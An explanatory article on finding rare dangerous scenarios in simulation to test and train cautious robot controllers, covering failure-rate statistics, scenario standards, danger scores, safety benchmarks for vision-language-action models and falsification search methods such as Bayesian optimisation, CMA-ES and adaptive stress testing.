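# Searching simulators for rare and dangerous scenarios to train cautious robots

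## Why robots must be trained on hazards they rarely meet

Before a robot works among people, its builders can search a simulator for situations in which its controller would hurt somebody. Engineers developed this technique to test automated cars and aircraft collision-avoidance systems, for which it produces a list of failures or an estimate of how often they will occur. Robot builders can also train the controller on the situations they find, in the hope that it will behave more carefully in these and similar ones. Ordinary training gives the controller little practice with such situations, because they make up a tiny share of those the robot meets.

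### The robot, the simulator and the blind corner

Roboticists call a robot's learned controller a policy, π. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Lee, 2026), a set of university lecture notes, defines a policy as a rule that maps the robot's observations to actions. If the robot takes orders, the policy also receives the instruction as input. A simulator is a program that computes what would happen if the policy controlled the robot, including the physics, the camera images and the movements of any people nearby. Its adjustable parameters include the friction of the floor, the positions of objects and the moment at which a person appears. One setting of all the parameters is a scenario, θ.

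The nominal distribution over scenarios, p, describes how often engineers expect each scenario to occur in real use. The training distribution, q, describes how often the policy meets each scenario in training. The two need not be equal, and much of the subject is about how far q should differ from p. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, name expert knowledge and recorded data as the two sources for p. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, fitted theirs to public recordings of highway traffic. It is hard to think of a comparable record for office corridors, so for an indoor robot p will often be partly a guess.

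In this example, which uses invented figures, a delivery robot carries a hot drink round a blind corner. Its current policy is to round the corner at full speed. In 1 run in 1,000 a person steps out, and 1 in 10 of these encounters ends in a collision. So 1 run in 10,000 ends in a dangerous failure, meaning an outcome that does harm or breaks a stated safety condition. Arriving late, or not at all, is a different kind of failure.

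### How a policy learns

In reinforcement learning, the policy learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator. A reward function scores each step of a run. For the delivery robot, it might add a little for progress towards the customer, and subtract a little for spilled coffee and a lot for a collision. The return is the sum of these rewards over the run, often with later ones counting for less. The training algorithm runs the policy many times and estimates a gradient, the direction in which to change the policy's parameters so that actions with high returns become more likely. As Lee points out, these estimates can be noisy, and the procedure doesn't guarantee that every action of the finished policy is safe. In simulation, the robot can collide with people as often as training requires without hurting anyone, but the policy learns only from what happens in its runs.

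Imitation learning, whose simplest form is behaviour cloning, needs no reward. A person demonstrates the task, typically by steering the robot remotely, and training fits the policy to predict the person's action from what the robot sensed at that moment. O'Kelly and colleagues note the well-known weakness that such policies perform poorly in situations absent from the demonstrations. Hazards are almost systematically absent because competent demonstrators avoid near-collisions, so their recordings contain few examples of how to get out of one, and nobody wants to stage the missing examples with a real passer-by.

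Many robots that follow language run on a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Developers build a VLA by taking a vision-language model, a network pretrained on images and text from the web, and fine-tuning it to output robot actions. In the π0 family, a second, smaller network generates short chunks of continuous motion, according to *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), a report on a household-robot competition. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam, 2026), a survey of 89 works, puts most recent VLAs at 3 to 7 billion parameters and the robot data behind π0 at about 10,000 hours of remotely steered operation. Developers typically train these models on demonstrations, each with images, actions and a written instruction, according to *LA4VLA* (2026), a paper on pretraining them. A VLA therefore mostly imitates what it was shown. Its web pretraining may well include the fact that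 hot coffee scalds, but the robot data will seldom show how to carry hot coffee safely around a corner.

### What rarity costs

Suppose the builder wants to know the collision rate of the delivery robot. The plain way is to draw scenarios from p, run the policy in each, and count. O'Kelly and colleagues give the standard result for this. If the true failure probability is P and the number of runs is N, the relative standard error of the estimate is

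√((1 − P) / (N × P)),

so for small P an error of ε requires about N = 1/(P × ε²) runs. With P = 1/10,000 and ε = 10%, that is 1/(0.0001 × 0.01), or a million runs. The reason is easy to see. A million runs produce about 100 collisions, and a count of 100 typically varies by about 10 from one test to the next. Precision depends on the number of collisions in the sample, and each one takes 10,000 runs to turn up. Greater precision is expensive, because ε enters as a square: *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) arrives at ten million runs for a 1% error on an event ten times as common as this collision.

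At half a minute per run, a single real robot would need almost a year of nonstop operation to complete a million runs, and would hit about a hundred people. A thousand simulated copies running in parallel at real speed would finish in a little over eight hours. That is manageable for a single test, but the builder has to repeat the test whenever the policy changes, and a policy that is ten times safer takes ten times as many runs to measure. Smaller tests can be badly misleading, because after 10,000 runs there is still a 37% chance of having seen no collisions. Importance sampling can reduce the number of runs needed by sampling hazards more often than they occur under p, then weighting the results to correct for this.

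Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that rarity hinders learning as well as testing, because almost none of the data carries information about the event that matters. If the delivery robot trains by reinforcement learning on batches of 1,000 runs drawn from p, a batch contains one step-out on average, and more than a third of batches contain none. About nine batches in ten contain no collision. If the reward favours speed, those nine push the policy towards taking the corner faster, and the tenth brings a large penalty that pushes it hard the other way. Each update is therefore mostly noise, even if the updates are right on average.

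Liu and Feng state this as a theorem. They call runs that bear on safety "critical" and the rest "normal", and assume that the normal runs' contributions to the gradient average to zero, so they only add noise to the estimate. The ordinary estimate averages over all runs in a batch. The alternative uses the same batch but sets every normal run's contribution to zero before averaging. Both are correct on average, but the ordinary estimate has at least 1/ρ times the variance, where ρ is the share of critical runs. If the step-outs are the critical runs, ρ is 1/1,000, and the ordinary estimate needs about a thousand times as many runs to be equally precise.

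Liu and Feng write that variance grows exponentially with rarity, but they measure rarity by the number of zeros in the probability (3 for one in a thousand), so the variance ratio grows only in inverse proportion to the probability itself. Their theorem also assumes that critical and normal runs contribute gradients of similar size. They defend this mainly for the start of training, when the network's weights are still random, and they regard both of the theorem's assumptions as conveniences for the proof. The argument applies only to the part of the objective that concerns collisions, because ordinary runs teach the delivery robot plenty about steering and not spilling. Within those limits, it seems sound to measure the difficulty this way, and the batch arithmetic above does not depend on the theorem.

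The theorem doesn't solve the problem that step-outs are rare. Ignoring the normal runs removes noise, but both estimates still use the same runs, and on average only one in a thousand contains a step-out. In a simulator, the engineer can get more step-outs by choosing θ to change the situations the policy encounters.

An earlier preprint, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022), argues that the critical set must include near-misses as well as crashes, because the gradient depends on the contrast between actions that ended in a penalty and actions that avoided it. The delivery robot therefore needs the nine in ten step-outs that end well as much as the one that does not. Failures also become rarer as the policy gets safer, so a policy that keeps training on p has less and less to learn from.

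Liu and Feng discuss training on more rare-event data as one of several remedies. Another is better generalisation, since people learn to drive in under a hundred hours without needing to crash to learn. A third is to make the hazard less common, through hard rules or sensors built into the surroundings. For a single known corner, a mirror or a fixed speed limit would probably be cheaper and more reliable than any training. The case for searching and training rests on hazards that nobody thought to write a rule for, in particular unlucky combinations of conditions that are harmless one at a time.

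### The loop and its weak points

The procedure searches the simulator for scenarios in which the current policy fails dangerously, selects some of them, and trains the policy on a distribution q that includes them. It then repeats the search because training has changed the policy.

A search proposes a scenario, runs the policy in it, and computes a danger score, which measures how close the run came to a dangerous failure. A simple score is the shortest distance between the robot and a person during the run. The search uses the score to choose the next scenario. For the blind corner, it might shift when the person steps out a little at a time until the robot and the person collide. Corso and colleagues observe that looking for rare failures at random, without such guidance, can be hopelessly slow. The results of a search are only as good as the simulator. If the simulated floor grips better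 than the real one, the search will miss collisions that the real robot would have, and if the simulated people never hesitate or look up, it will return collisions that are very unlikely to happen. The score can also mislead. If it is based on distance alone, it will rate a run as safe even when the robot swerves past a child and empties the cup over her.

Some failures are more useful for training than others, and some cannot be avoided. When somebody runs into the back of a robot that is already standing still, no policy could have prevented the collision, and training on many such cases penalises the robot without teaching it anything. A useful scenario is solvable, meaning that at least one possible policy avoids the dangerous failure, but this is sometimes hard to establish. O'Kelly and colleagues think that excluding crashes for which a car is not to blame involves subjective judgements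 of fault. One family of methods selects scenarios by regret, an estimate of how much better the best possible policy would have done than the robot's current policy in the same scenario.

Training on rare hazards can make a robot over-cautious, so that it slows, stops or refuses when doing so prevents too little harm to justify it. If people step out in half of the training runs, stopping dead at every corner may earn a good return under q, but the robot will be useless under p. Lee describes a related effect in domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's parameters at random during training. A policy trained on widely different dynamics may act conservatively even on the robot as designed. Training on hard cases can also erase competence on easy ones, and Lee advises keeping some earlier cases in the mix. Most seriously, the policy may learn to handle little beyond the specific failures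 that the search found and the training used. For example, it may brake for a person who steps out from the left at one particular distance without having learned anything about people who step out from the right.

The second search is supposed to expose this, but if it finds no failures, the policy may have improved or the search may be too weak to find those that remain. Corso and colleagues say that each additional run of this kind of testing builds confidence, but proving that no failures exist could take a prohibitive or even infinite number of runs. If the policy was trained on the failures that a given search tends to find, a low failure rate under the same search overstates its safety. A fairer test uses failures that the engineers held out of training, preferably including some that a different search found.

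### Caution and robustness

A robust policy still completes the task when something disturbs it. A robust robot can deliver coffee even if the floor is wet, the cup is heavier than usual, or somebody has moved a chair. A cautious policy gives up some speed or task success to lower the chance of harm where harm is possible. A cautious robot slows before a corner and waits if a person is standing there, even if the coffee gets cold. A robot can have either property without the other. It might have excellent grip but recklessly take every corner at full speed. Another robot might slow down for the corner and then get stuck behind the chair.

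In testing theory, Corso and colleagues draw a similar distinction between safety properties, which require that a bad event never happens, and liveness properties, which require that a good event eventually does. A robot that never leaves its charging station satisfies every safety property but does no work, so caution always has to be weighed against the work it delays or prevents. Suppose a robot would have one collision at a corner in every 10,000 runs, and slowing down there prevents it but adds two seconds to each run. That is about five and a half hours of delay for each collision avoided. Most people would accept that delay to prevent a scald, but few would accept it to keep a few drops off the carpet. Someone has to decide how much the harm matters, because searching the simulator can't determine whether preventing it is worth the delay.

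Much of the evidence in this field is about robustness. Kadam reviews findings that some VLAs with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene. This is worrying, but it doesn't tell us whether the robots became dangerous or merely unsuccessful. A success rate can even penalize caution, since a robot that waits for a pedestrian and runs out of time scores zero, while one that brushes past her and delivers the drink gets full marks. To show that a policy is cautious, researchers need to measure both how often it fails dangerously when the hazard is present and how much time or success it loses when the hazard is absent.

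## Describing scenarios and scoring danger: what carries over from driving tests

Before a search, engineers have to decide which features of the world the simulator may vary and how to score what happens. Testers of automated cars have worked on both problems for longer than most robot builders have. Robot builders can reuse much of the testers' method but not their data.

### Three levels of description

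Engineers on PEGASUS, a German research project on testing automated driving, described scenarios at three levels. A functional scenario is a description in words. A logical scenario turns the words into parameters and gives each one a range. A concrete scenario fixes every parameter at a single value, so that a simulator can run it. With invented ranges, the delivery robot's corner looks like this:

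| Level | The blind corner |
|---|---|
| Functional | A robot carrying a hot drink rounds a blind corner and a person steps out. |
| Logical | Gap between robot and person at that moment: 0.3–3 m. Person's speed: 0–2 m/s. Floor friction: 0.2–0.8. Side: left or right. |
| Concrete | Gap 0.9 m, speed 1.4 m/s, friction 0.4, from the left. |

The concrete scenario is θ. The logical scenario is the space the search explores to find θ, and p is a distribution over that space. The table doesn't include a dog, so the search will never find a collision with one, however long it runs.

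The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) recommends a similar progression for automated cars on limited-access highways. Under ISO 34502, *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), engineers first specify the relevant scenario space. They then look for risk factors, meaning conditions that make harm more likely or worse, and work towards concrete tests. The standard counts a scenario as hazardous if harm will occur unless something other than the automated car prevents it. Robot builders would do well to borrow this definition. If the person at the corner jumps back just in time, there is no collision, but the robot did nothing to avoid one. When simulated pedestrians are quick to dodge, a test that counts only collisions will miss such failures.

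ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), numbered ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise although no part is faulty, for example because the software misreads its surroundings. It divides scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are hazardous and whether engineers know about them. The worrying scenarios are both hazardous and unknown. ISO 34502 suggests looking for them by varying some properties of known hazardous scenarios, which is close to what a simulator search does. This can reveal an unknown combination of known parameters, but discovering a parameter nobody has considered, such as the presence of dogs, probably requires somebody to read incident reports or watch robots at work.

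The 2022 editions of both standards are still current. In 2025, ISO published ISO 34505, a companion to ISO 34502 on evaluating scenarios and turning them into test cases. In July 2026, it began studying a working draft of the next edition of ISO 21448.

### Hazards without a measured rate

One annex of ISO 34502 deals with whether engineers have enough traffic data to set their parameter ranges. Builders of home and workshop robots mostly have no comparable data, so they often call a hazard rare without a measured rate to support it. Instead, they usually have a range for each parameter and a convention for sampling it.

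Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, built a parameter space of this kind for a simulated arm that picks up an object and puts it down elsewhere:

| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Friction coefficient | 0.05–1.2 |
| Object mass | 0.05–2 kg |
| Centre-of-mass offset | 0–0.4 |
| Object size | 2–12 cm |
| Error in joint positions | 0–0.04 radians |
| Number of obstacles | 0–5 |
| Object shape | box, cylinder, sphere or irregular |
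| Placement | several positions and angles |

A run fails if the gripper closes without touching the object (grasp miss), the object falls on the way (grip loss), the arm touches something other than the object (collision), or 15 seconds pass (timeout). Kim treats only collisions as hard safety violations.

The main experiments tested a hand-written script rather than a learned policy. The first stage spread 10,000 runs of a Franka Panda arm evenly over the space using Latin hypercube sampling, which cuts each continuous parameter's range into as many slices as there are runs and uses each slice once. The script succeeded in 33.3% of these runs. For the second stage, Kim divided each continuous range into ten bins and kept those with success rates between 30% and 70%, on the reasoning that bins where the script nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails are little help in finding the boundary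 between success and failure. Kim then ran 10,000 more scenarios inside the narrowed ranges. The whole campaign, including another 10,000 runs on a second arm, took under 14 hours on one graphics card.

From the 20,000 Franka runs Kim fitted a boundary at which success and failure are equally likely. For an object of mass m kilograms, it lies at a friction of

μ\* = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m).

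A 0.1 kg object needs a friction of about 0.43, and a 1 kg object needs 0.82. (Kim's text gives 0.62 for the heavier object, which doesn't match the formula.) A builder can use these figures to decide which objects the arm should leave alone.

The second stage seems to have helped only a little. The score for Kim's model of failure risk rose from 0.754 to 0.780. This score is the chance that the model ranks a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one, so guessing would score 0.5. Kim reports the same 0.754 for the first 10,000 runs and for a uniform campaign of 20,000, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from focusing on the boundary and how much from doubling the data. Coverage of the boundary zone was 31.1%, below the expected level of roughly 40%. One likely reason is that the method narrows each parameter separately, which produces a box, while the real boundary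 runs diagonally across friction and mass.

A more basic problem for finding dangerous failures is that the boundary separates success from failure, not safe from dangerous. Only 20.4% of the failures were collisions. The arm succeeded most often with high-friction objects, yet based on Kim's counts, nearly half of all collisions happened at frictions above about 0.77. Kim's explanation is that a slipping gripper runs out of time, whereas a firm grip brings a greater risk of hitting obstacles. A search that favors slippery objects because they fail most often would therefore move away from many of the collisions.

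The 33.3% success rate depends on how Kim sampled friction, so it doesn't describe any real workplace either. Kim sampled evenly on a logarithmic scale, which puts about 72% of the first-stage runs below 0.49, the friction at which success crosses 50%. Sampling evenly on a linear scale would have put about 38% there, and the failure rate would have been quite different for the same robot and friction range. All of these results come from simulation, and Kim plans 500 runs on a real arm to see whether the boundary holds.

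### Five scores for one run

Suppose a person steps out 2.8 m ahead of the delivery robot, sees it and freezes, and the robot brakes late. The engineers have a rule that whenever a person is closer than 1.5 m, the robot must move slower than 0.5 m/s. Signal temporal logic is a notation for rules about quantities that change over time. In it, with d for distance and v for speed, the rule reads

□(d < 1.5 ⇒ v < 0.5),

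where □ means "at every moment". The robustness of a rule is the margin by which a run keeps or breaks it. As Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *Part-X*, explain, it is positive when the run satisfies the rule and negative when it doesn't. This rule holds at any moment when the person is far enough away or the robot is slow enough, so the margin at that moment is the larger of d − 1.5 and 0.5 − v. The robustness of the whole run is the smallest margin in it.

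| Time | Distance d | Speed v | Time to collision | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 2.8 m | 1.2 m/s | 2.3 s | +1.3 |
| 1 s | 1.7 m | 1.0 m/s | 1.7 s | +0.2 |
| 2 s | 0.9 m | 0.7 m/s | 1.3 s | −0.2 |
| 3 s | 0.4 m | 0.3 m/s | 1.3 s | +0.2 |

The robustness is −0.2 because the robot was 0.2 m/s too fast after two seconds. The run counts as safe on a yes/no collision score, and the contact force is zero. The minimum distance is 0.4 m, and the minimum time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) is 1.3 seconds.

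Each of these scores misses some kinds of danger. Minimum distance ignores speed, so passing somebody slowly counts the same as rushing past. Time to collision accounts for speed but has no finite value when the gap isn't closing, even if the robot is holding a scalding cup over somebody's hand. Contact force measures how hard a blow was but is zero for every miss, and minimum distance is zero for every contact, however gentle, so a sensible compromise is to use distance until something touches and force afterwards.

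Robustness can cover any rule that engineers can write down, but it can mix units. In this example, the margin is in metres when the distance term sets it and in metres per second when the speed term does. A robot passing 1.7 m away at full speed and one moving at 0.3 m/s right beside the person both score +0.2, but it would be odd to call them equally safe. Corso and colleagues warn that variables with large numerical values can dominate the score. Rescaling helps, but engineers need to know each variable's range to do it.

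A search needs a graded score because it has to learn from runs that don't fail. Under p, 9,999 delivery runs in 10,000 end without a collision, and a yes/no score gives them all the same value, whether the robot missed the person by five centimetres or five metres. The search therefore picks scenarios without guidance until one happens to end in a collision. If the score is minimum distance, and making the person step out 0.2 seconds later shrinks the gap from 0.4 m to 0.2 m, the search can try a longer delay next. Pedrielli and colleagues point out that even with a graded score, methods that only follow local improvements often get stuck, because robustness can rise and fall irregularly across the search space.

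### Safe failures and dangerous successes

Task failures, which most benchmarks already record, can't fully replace a danger score because policies that fail equally often can differ in how often they collide. In Kim's experiments with VLAs, seven models attempted 68 scenarios and all of them scored 0%, while the script completed every one. SmolVLA collided with something in 66 runs and a fine-tuned version of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 in none, but a search for task failures would treat these two policies as equally bad. GR00T's lack of collisions isn't evidence of caution, since it missed the object every time and finished in 2.2 seconds on average.

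Kim blames the zeros on differences between simulators, because the same GR00T model had scored 97.65% on LIBERO, a tabletop benchmark that runs in another simulator. That is plausible, but the zeros could also come from a mismatch in how the test passed images and commands to the models. The script's success doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that the tasks are possible.

In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 24 policies that mostly succeed. They ran each one on LIBERO, the simulated kitchens of RoboCasa-365, or both, and scored the runs against eight kinds of safety rule. The limits include 200 newtons of contact force, 5 mm of movement for objects the robot should leave alone, and 15° of tilt for a carried object. A rule applies only where the task permits it, so the tilt limit doesn't apply to putting a bottle in a wine rack, which requires tilting the bottle.

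Fifteen policies succeeded in over 90% of their LIBERO runs, but each broke a rule in 18% to 28% of runs. In the kitchens, each policy broke at least one rule in 38% to 56% of its successful runs. Policies that succeeded more often didn't reliably follow the rules more often. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 completed 81.9% of its kitchen runs and GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 completed 43.1%, but both followed all the rules in about half of their runs.

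Task success is a partial guide to safety. In the main comparison of 18,000 runs, 58% of failed runs broke a rule, compared with 22% of successful ones. But 3,324 successful runs were unsafe, and a search for failed tasks would miss all of them.

How alarming these figures are depends on where the limits are set. In the kitchens, the average share of runs without a violation is 26.3% with a force limit of 100 newtons, 49.1% with 200 and 76.8% with 500. On LIBERO, the typical force violation lasts a single control step of 50 milliseconds, and Fan and colleagues accept that the physics engine is partly responsible for the size of such brief peaks. None of the scenes contain people, and a run may count as unsafe because the robot nudged a salt shaker by 6 mm. The figures are strong evidence that a success rate doesn't measure rule-breaking, but much weaker evidence of how often these robots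 would hurt someone.

Fan and colleagues compare violations measured in different units by dividing the size of each by a fixed scale for its rule and capping the result at 1. With a limit of 200 newtons and a severe level of 400, a contact of 201 newtons scores 0.005 and one of 300 scores 0.5. The score is useful for ranking violations but would be a poor guide for finding the first one, because every safe run scores zero.

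They also used their safety labels to train a VLA called π0.5. They paired successful runs that began in the same state, one safe and one unsafe, and trained the policy to prefer the safe one. On new starting states, the share of runs without a violation rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three repetitions, while the success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. Success labels could not have provided this training signal, because both runs in every pair succeeded.

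### Possible, plausible, solvable

When a search finds a failure, the cause may be the scenario rather than the policy. Engineers should check that the scenario is physically possible, plausible and solvable before training on it. They can discard a scenario that doesn't pass, or repair it, as the Q-DEG method does with its scenes.

A physically possible scenario is one that could exist. Kim sampled mass and size independently, so the ranges in ROBOGATE allow a 2 cm cube that weighs 2 kg, which is about eleven times as dense as osmium, the densest natural element. Kim acknowledges that mass and size are correlated in real objects. Software can catch many impossible scenarios by checking densities and looking for objects that overlap at the start of a run.

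A plausible scenario is one that engineers could reasonably expect where the robot will work. ISO 34502 calls for risk factors that are "reasonably foreseeable". A person sprinting round a corner at 6 m/s is physically possible anywhere, but foreseeable in a school and rather unlikely in an archive. Without a measured p, someone has to judge plausibility, and the people who work in the building are probably best placed to do so. Corso and colleagues describe driving searches that score plausibility by penalising simulated drivers who break traffic laws, but few such rules govern behaviour in a kitchen. An overly strict plausibility test could also exclude the unforeseen hazards that justify the search, because they tend to look implausible at first.

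Whether a scenario is solvable depends partly on when the run begins. Suppose the floor friction is 0.4 and the robot takes 0.2 seconds to react. At 1.2 m/s it travels 24 cm before braking and another 18 cm before it stops. If a run begins at that speed with a person 30 cm ahead, no policy can avoid the collision. If the same run begins five metres earlier, a policy that approaches the corner at 0.3 m/s can stop within about 7 cm. The longer run can teach the robot to slow down before corners, whereas the short one only penalizes it for a collision it couldn't avoid. A generator rewarded only for failures will still produce the short one.

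The simplest proof that a scenario is solvable is a policy that solves it, as Kim's script did for the 68 test scenarios. For cars, ISO 34502 gives the example of requiring the system to prevent any accident that a competent and careful human driver could prevent. Failing to find a solution doesn't prove that there is none. In one RoboCasa-365 task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful run of every policy broke a rule, and Fan and colleagues leave open whether the violation is avoidable. If avoiding harm is all that counts, a robot that never leaves its charging station solves nearly every scenario, so for training it makes sense to ask for a policy that avoids the collision and still delivers the drink in a reasonable time.

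## Search algorithms that find dangerous failures

Once engineers have parameter ranges and a danger score, finding a failure becomes an optimisation problem. Let f(θ) be the robustness of the run that scenario θ produces, so that f is negative when the robot breaks the safety rule. Falsification is the search for any θ with f(θ) < 0, and most methods search by trying to minimise f. Nobody has a formula for f, so every method relies on the scores of past runs. The methods differ mainly in how they use those scores to pick the next θ.

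### Random and grid search

Random search draws each scenario independently from the parameter ranges, or from p if there is one, and returns the ones that fail. Grid search tries every combination of a few chosen values. With eight parameters and ten values each, that is 100 million runs, and a failure that occurs only within a narrow range of values can still fall between the grid points. Neither method uses earlier results to choose the next scenario, so if the robot misses a person by five centimetres in one run, the search is no more likely to try a similar scenario next.

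Random search is still worth running because it is simple, easy to run in parallel, and makes few assumptions about where failures occur. It works well when failures are common, but badly when they are as rare as the delivery robot's collisions.

### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation suits slow simulators, where the extra computation between runs takes little time compared with the runs themselves. It fits a surrogate, a statistical model that predicts the scores of untested scenarios, to the scenarios run so far and their scores. The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process. Its prediction m(θ) combines the earlier scores, relying most on those from similar scenarios. It also gives a standard deviation σ(θ), which is small near tested scenarios and large far from them.

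A second rule then picks the next test. Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization*, choose the scenario with the lowest plausible score:

θ_next = the θ that minimises m(θ) − √β × σ(θ),

where β sets how much weight uncertainty gets. Suppose √β is 2 and the score is the robot's margin in metres. For a person who steps out after 1 second, close to a case already tested, the surrogate predicts 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.05. For a delay of 2 seconds, which is unexplored, it predicts 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.4. The lower bounds are 0.2 and −0.2, so the search tries the longer delay, even though its predicted score is safer. If the run turns out fine, the uncertainty there shrinks and the search may go back to the shorter delay. It returns the worst scenario it found and a rough map of where others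 may lie.

The method fails when the surrogate fits badly. Gaussian processes usually assume that the score varies smoothly, but combining rules produces kinks. If the robot must both keep clear of people and hold the cup level, the overall margin is the smaller of two margins, and it bends sharply where the smaller margin switches from one rule to the other. Ghosh and colleagues therefore fit a separate surrogate to each rule and then combine the predictions. They report that this finds violations faster than earlier approaches that did not account for how the rules fit together. Corso and colleagues add that Gaussian processes work poorly with many parameters or many runs. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, a 2026 review, still cites the approach among the more advanced ways to deal with mismatches between simulator and robot.

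Bayesian optimisation's advantage over random search can be small. Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2022), in *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, tested a policy that balances a pole on a moving cart. After 25 rounds, the worst violation averaged −0.098 for random search, −0.099 for ordinary Bayesian optimisation and −0.102 for their own version, which can also run tests in a cruder simulator that needs less computation. They count this as an improvement, but the set-up probably made failures too easy to find. Their rule requires the cart to stay within 1 unit of the centre and the pole within 9° of vertical, while the search could shift the position by up to 2 units and the angle by up to 11.5°. If those shifts apply to the starting state, about 60% of random draws break the rule before the policy acts.

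### Evolutionary search and CMA-ES

Evolutionary methods keep a population of scenarios, discard the safer ones and produce new scenarios by varying or combining the rest. The best-known version for continuous parameters is CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy. It takes a starting point m, a step size s and a covariance matrix C, which describes the shape of a cloud of scenarios around m. In each round it draws a few dozen scenarios from the cloud, runs them and ranks them by danger. In simplified form, the update is

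m_new = Σ wᵢθᵢ

C_new = (1 − c)C + c Σ wᵢ(θᵢ − m)(θᵢ − m)ᵀ / s²,

where the sums run over the most dangerous scenarios, the weights wᵢ favour the top of the ranking and add up to 1, and c is a learning rate. The first line moves the cloud towards danger. The second stretches it in the directions that led there. The full algorithm also lengthens its steps when successive moves agree and shortens them when they cancel out.

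At the blind corner, a fast walker must set out later than a slow one to meet the robot, so the collisions lie along a diagonal when speed is plotted against delay. After some rounds, the cloud of sampled scenarios will tilt to follow that diagonal. Kim's method could not do this because it narrows each parameter separately.

CMA-ES returns the most dangerous scenario it has seen, usually with many near-copies. It typically fails when its sampling distribution narrows around a near-miss that no small change can turn into a collision. It may then stay there and miss a real collision elsewhere. Corso and colleagues call the method effective for global optimisation, whereas Pedrielli and colleagues class it with the local searches that get trapped. Both descriptions can be fair, since the result depends heavily on how wide the initial distribution is, and restarting from several places is an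 easy precaution. CMA-ES also needs a graded score to rank scenarios, because a yes/no score leaves every safe scenario tied. The cross-entropy method, which also refits a sampling distribution to the most dangerous runs, is more commonly used to estimate failure rates.

### Choosing a disturbance at every step

The methods described so far usually fix θ before the run begins. But a person at a corner can hesitate, speed up or turn back at any moment. If the simulated person has three options at each of 20 steps, θ becomes a list of 20 choices, and there are about 3.5 billion possible runs. Many of these runs begin the same way, so once a sequential search has steered the robot and the person into a promising position, it can try several continuations from there.

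One family of search algorithms is adapted from path planning. A rapidly exploring random tree picks a random target state, finds the nearest state it has already reached, and applies a disturbance there to push the simulation towards the target. Corso and colleagues note that its performance depends on how it measures the distance between states, and that it needs a simulator that can restart from a chosen state or replay a run exactly. The tree can also grow too large to be practical for long runs.

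Adaptive stress testing treats the disturbances as the moves of a second agent that plays against the system. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give this agent the following reward for choosing disturbance x in state s:

| When | Reward R(s, x) |
|---|---|
| The run ends in a failure | R_E, a constant of zero or more |
| The run ends without a failure | −d, where d is the miss distance |
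| At every earlier step | log p(x \| s) |

Here p(x | s) is the probability of x in ordinary use, or the probability density if the disturbances are continuous. Adding logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among runs that fail, the agent gets the highest reward for the most likely one.

Suppose a simulated person makes four moves before the run ends. In run A, the moves have probabilities 0.6, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.6, and the robot hits the person. In run B, the person breaks into a sprint, so the probabilities are 0.6, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.6, and the robot hits them again. The logarithms sum to −3.1 for A and −7.0 for B, so A scores higher, being 48 times as likely. In run C, all four moves have probability 0.6 and the robot passes at 0.4 m, which gives a score of −2.0 − 0.4 = −2.4. If R_E is zero, C scores higher than both collisions, and the agent learns to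 produce ordinary, harmless runs. Setting R_E to 10 raises A's score to 6.9, well above C's.

According to *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), testers generally set R_E to zero, so the penalty for a miss has to be large enough to outweigh the logarithms. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, warn that rewarding likely moves can steer the agent away from failures, especially when there is no miss distance to guide it. They instead use Go-Explore, an algorithm that stores the states it has reached and explores onwards from them. In a simulated pedestrian crossing, it found collisions without using miss distance, including in cases where other reinforcement-learning methods failed.

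### Near-collisions between aircraft

Lee and colleagues applied adaptive stress testing to ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to replace TCAS. Both systems tell pilots to climb, descend or hold their course when another aircraft comes too close. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The disturbances were the pilots' own manoeuvres, which followed a statistical model of US radar data. The simulated pilots always obeyed instructions, after five seconds for the first and usually three for later ones.

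The team had the prototype only as compiled software, so it couldn't read or set the system's internal state. Instead, it let the search choose random seeds, the numbers that initialise a simulator's random-number generator. The simulator uses each seed to draw a manoeuvre from p, and the same sequence of seeds always reproduces the same flight. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of these sequences. It favours the seeds with the best results so far, with a bonus for those it has seldom tried, and occasionally adds a new seed. It then completes the flight with random seeds and updates its estimates along the path. It returns the sequence with the highest total reward, which engineers can replay.

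The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters. In a comparison with equal computing time, plain random sampling found none. The 18% is far above any real accident rate because the encounters began in positions likely to lead to trouble and the search steered the pilots from there. A later version of ACAS X had a near-collision rate of about 1.7 in 10,000 across nearly six million randomly sampled encounters. When the search found nothing, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether the encounter was safe or the search had missed a near-collision.

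In several failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five-second delay, so one pilot began an ordered climb from below the other aircraft. Other failures required a pilot to manoeuvre hard against the instruction before obeying it, or to swerve vertically at the last moment. Lee and colleagues consider these last-moment swerves even rarer than their model implies, because the simulator left out the early traffic alerts that make real pilots more careful. The likeliest failure is therefore only as credible as p, and for an indoor robot p is partly a guess. ACAS X could prevent some of these cases by intervening earlier, but it would then interrupt pilots more often, just as a robot that slows at every corner takes longer to make each delivery.

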